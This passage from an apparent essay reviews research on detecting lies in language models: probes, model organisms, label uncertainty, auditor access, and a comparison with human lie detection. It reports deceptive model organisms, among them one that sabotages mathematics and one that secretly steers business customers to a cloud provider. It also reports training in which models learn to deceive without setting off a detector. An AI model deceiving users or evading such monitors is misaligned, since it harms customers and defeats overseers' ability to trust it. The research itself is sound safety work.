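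Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect whether a model knows the answer, rather than whether it is lying. They wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, followed every question with the same denial, and took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, barely on a third, and not on the fourth. It may also partly reflect differences between the questions themselves, because a program that saw only their text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. When thresholds were set to flag 1% of honest answers as lies, none of the six detectors they compared in this way caught half of the lies on any model.

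The labels in this benchmark are also uncertain. One of its datasets treats wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects as evidence of lying. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. It disagreed with the key on about 30% of the questions, and with 34% of the labels on one model's supposed lies. The checking model makes mistakes too, but as Mercer's experience with her alloys showed, a measurement can be right when the expected value is wrong.

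### Probes with more training

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 163,016 conversations, many of them about whether an earlier answer had been truthful, and trained larger probes on about 153,000 of these. They tested the probes on eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The accuracy index was between 0.90 and 1.00 on five organisms, just over 0.80 on the two that have a fixed belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that sabotages mathematics.

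This is a great improvement, but it has limitations. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had also flagged, so another method could detect these lies too. On the typical organism, their probes also did no better than the much simpler method of asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to an admission and a denial.

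They explain the low figure for the mathematics saboteur by doubting the label. They suggest that the model may not believe, when asked, that it has this habit, and they report that the index rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the sabotage. They may be right, and Karl, who doesn't notice how he hires, would be a human parallel. But when the conversation includes an example, the denial contradicts it, and the probe was trained on that kind of falsehood. The result would be the same if the label were correct and the probe had missed a lie that nothing in the conversation revealed. Researchers who blame the label whenever the probe disagrees with it can never discover that the probe is faulty.

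Another of their model organisms secretly steers business customers towards a certain cloud provider but behaves normally with people on the free plan. The probe caught its denials of this goal almost perfectly when the prompt described a business customer, but flagged only 2% of them when it described a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays with free users has no such goal to hide. If so, an inspector using the free plan would hear a sincere denial from a model that deceives its paying customers.

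### How the methods do on the four marks

If the model is public, anyone with the hardware can run the same probe on the same answer and get the same score. No examination of Ana can be repeated so exactly. But the companies that own the most capable models seldom let outsiders record the models' activity. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used Liars' Bench to measure how much such access helps. An auditor who could see a single layer of activity did much better than one who saw only the text, and further layers added little. More access sometimes didn't help at all with kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on. A company could therefore open much less than the whole model, and cryptographic proofs could show that it had run the agreed test.

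Each method's error rate is specific to the collection of lies used to measure it. The same probe scored 0.85 on one collection and 0.52 on another, so someone who doesn't know what kind of lie a model would tell doesn't know which score to expect.

A test of sincerity should also be checked for both kinds of error, missing liars and accusing honest speakers. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models a game in which a scorekeeper reports points and may start lying. The models could not tell from the reports alone whether he was lying, so Nik Khah added one verified result that settled the question. A model with 72 billion parameters recognised the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also accused an honest one in 38% of games where nothing had changed. The models had to answer with one letter and could not reason first, so a judge that writes out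 its reasoning may do better.

The circularity undermines the third mark, testing against known cases. The cases that researchers know best are also narrow in subject. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* on a 2026 lie-detection contest noted that the lies mostly concerned facts that someone could check without understanding the liar's goals. Hardly any of this work tests whether a model means a promise, and none of these collections of cases includes an apology like Ana's.

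The evidence on the fourth mark is mostly discouraging. Cooney and colleagues did not train their organisms to evade the detectors, so even their low figures may overstate how well the methods work. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward during training. The model sometimes became honest and sometimes learned to deceive without setting off the detector. Unlike Ana, a model can learn to evade a detector without reading about it, because training can favour whatever gets past the detector even if nobody intends that.

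### Which obstacles also apply to people

Some of these difficulties come from the way people make language models. Nobody can give Ana a new belief about the sky in an afternoon, or make her a flat-earther with one line of instructions. Ben also doesn't have to establish that she has beliefs before asking whether she is hiding one. People do act, deceive themselves and behave differently in different company, but they usually have a life outside the conversation that shows which character is the real one.

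The circularity also applies to people. Studies of real lies have to identify them through confessions, documents or another detector, so they miss any lie that these sources don't reveal, whether a person or a machine told it.

Laboratory experiments avoid this by telling volunteers to lie, but then run into the problem that von Klinski and colleagues found in probes. A volunteer who says her card is the seven of clubs because the psychologist told her to is following an instruction. She deceives nobody who matters to her and will be paid either way. If her brain looks different from an honest volunteer's, the difference may come from obeying an odd request. Researchers could check this by asking other volunteers to obey equally odd requests while telling the truth, but they still couldn't check whether her brain would look the same if she were writing to a creditor and had a train to catch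 on Thursday.
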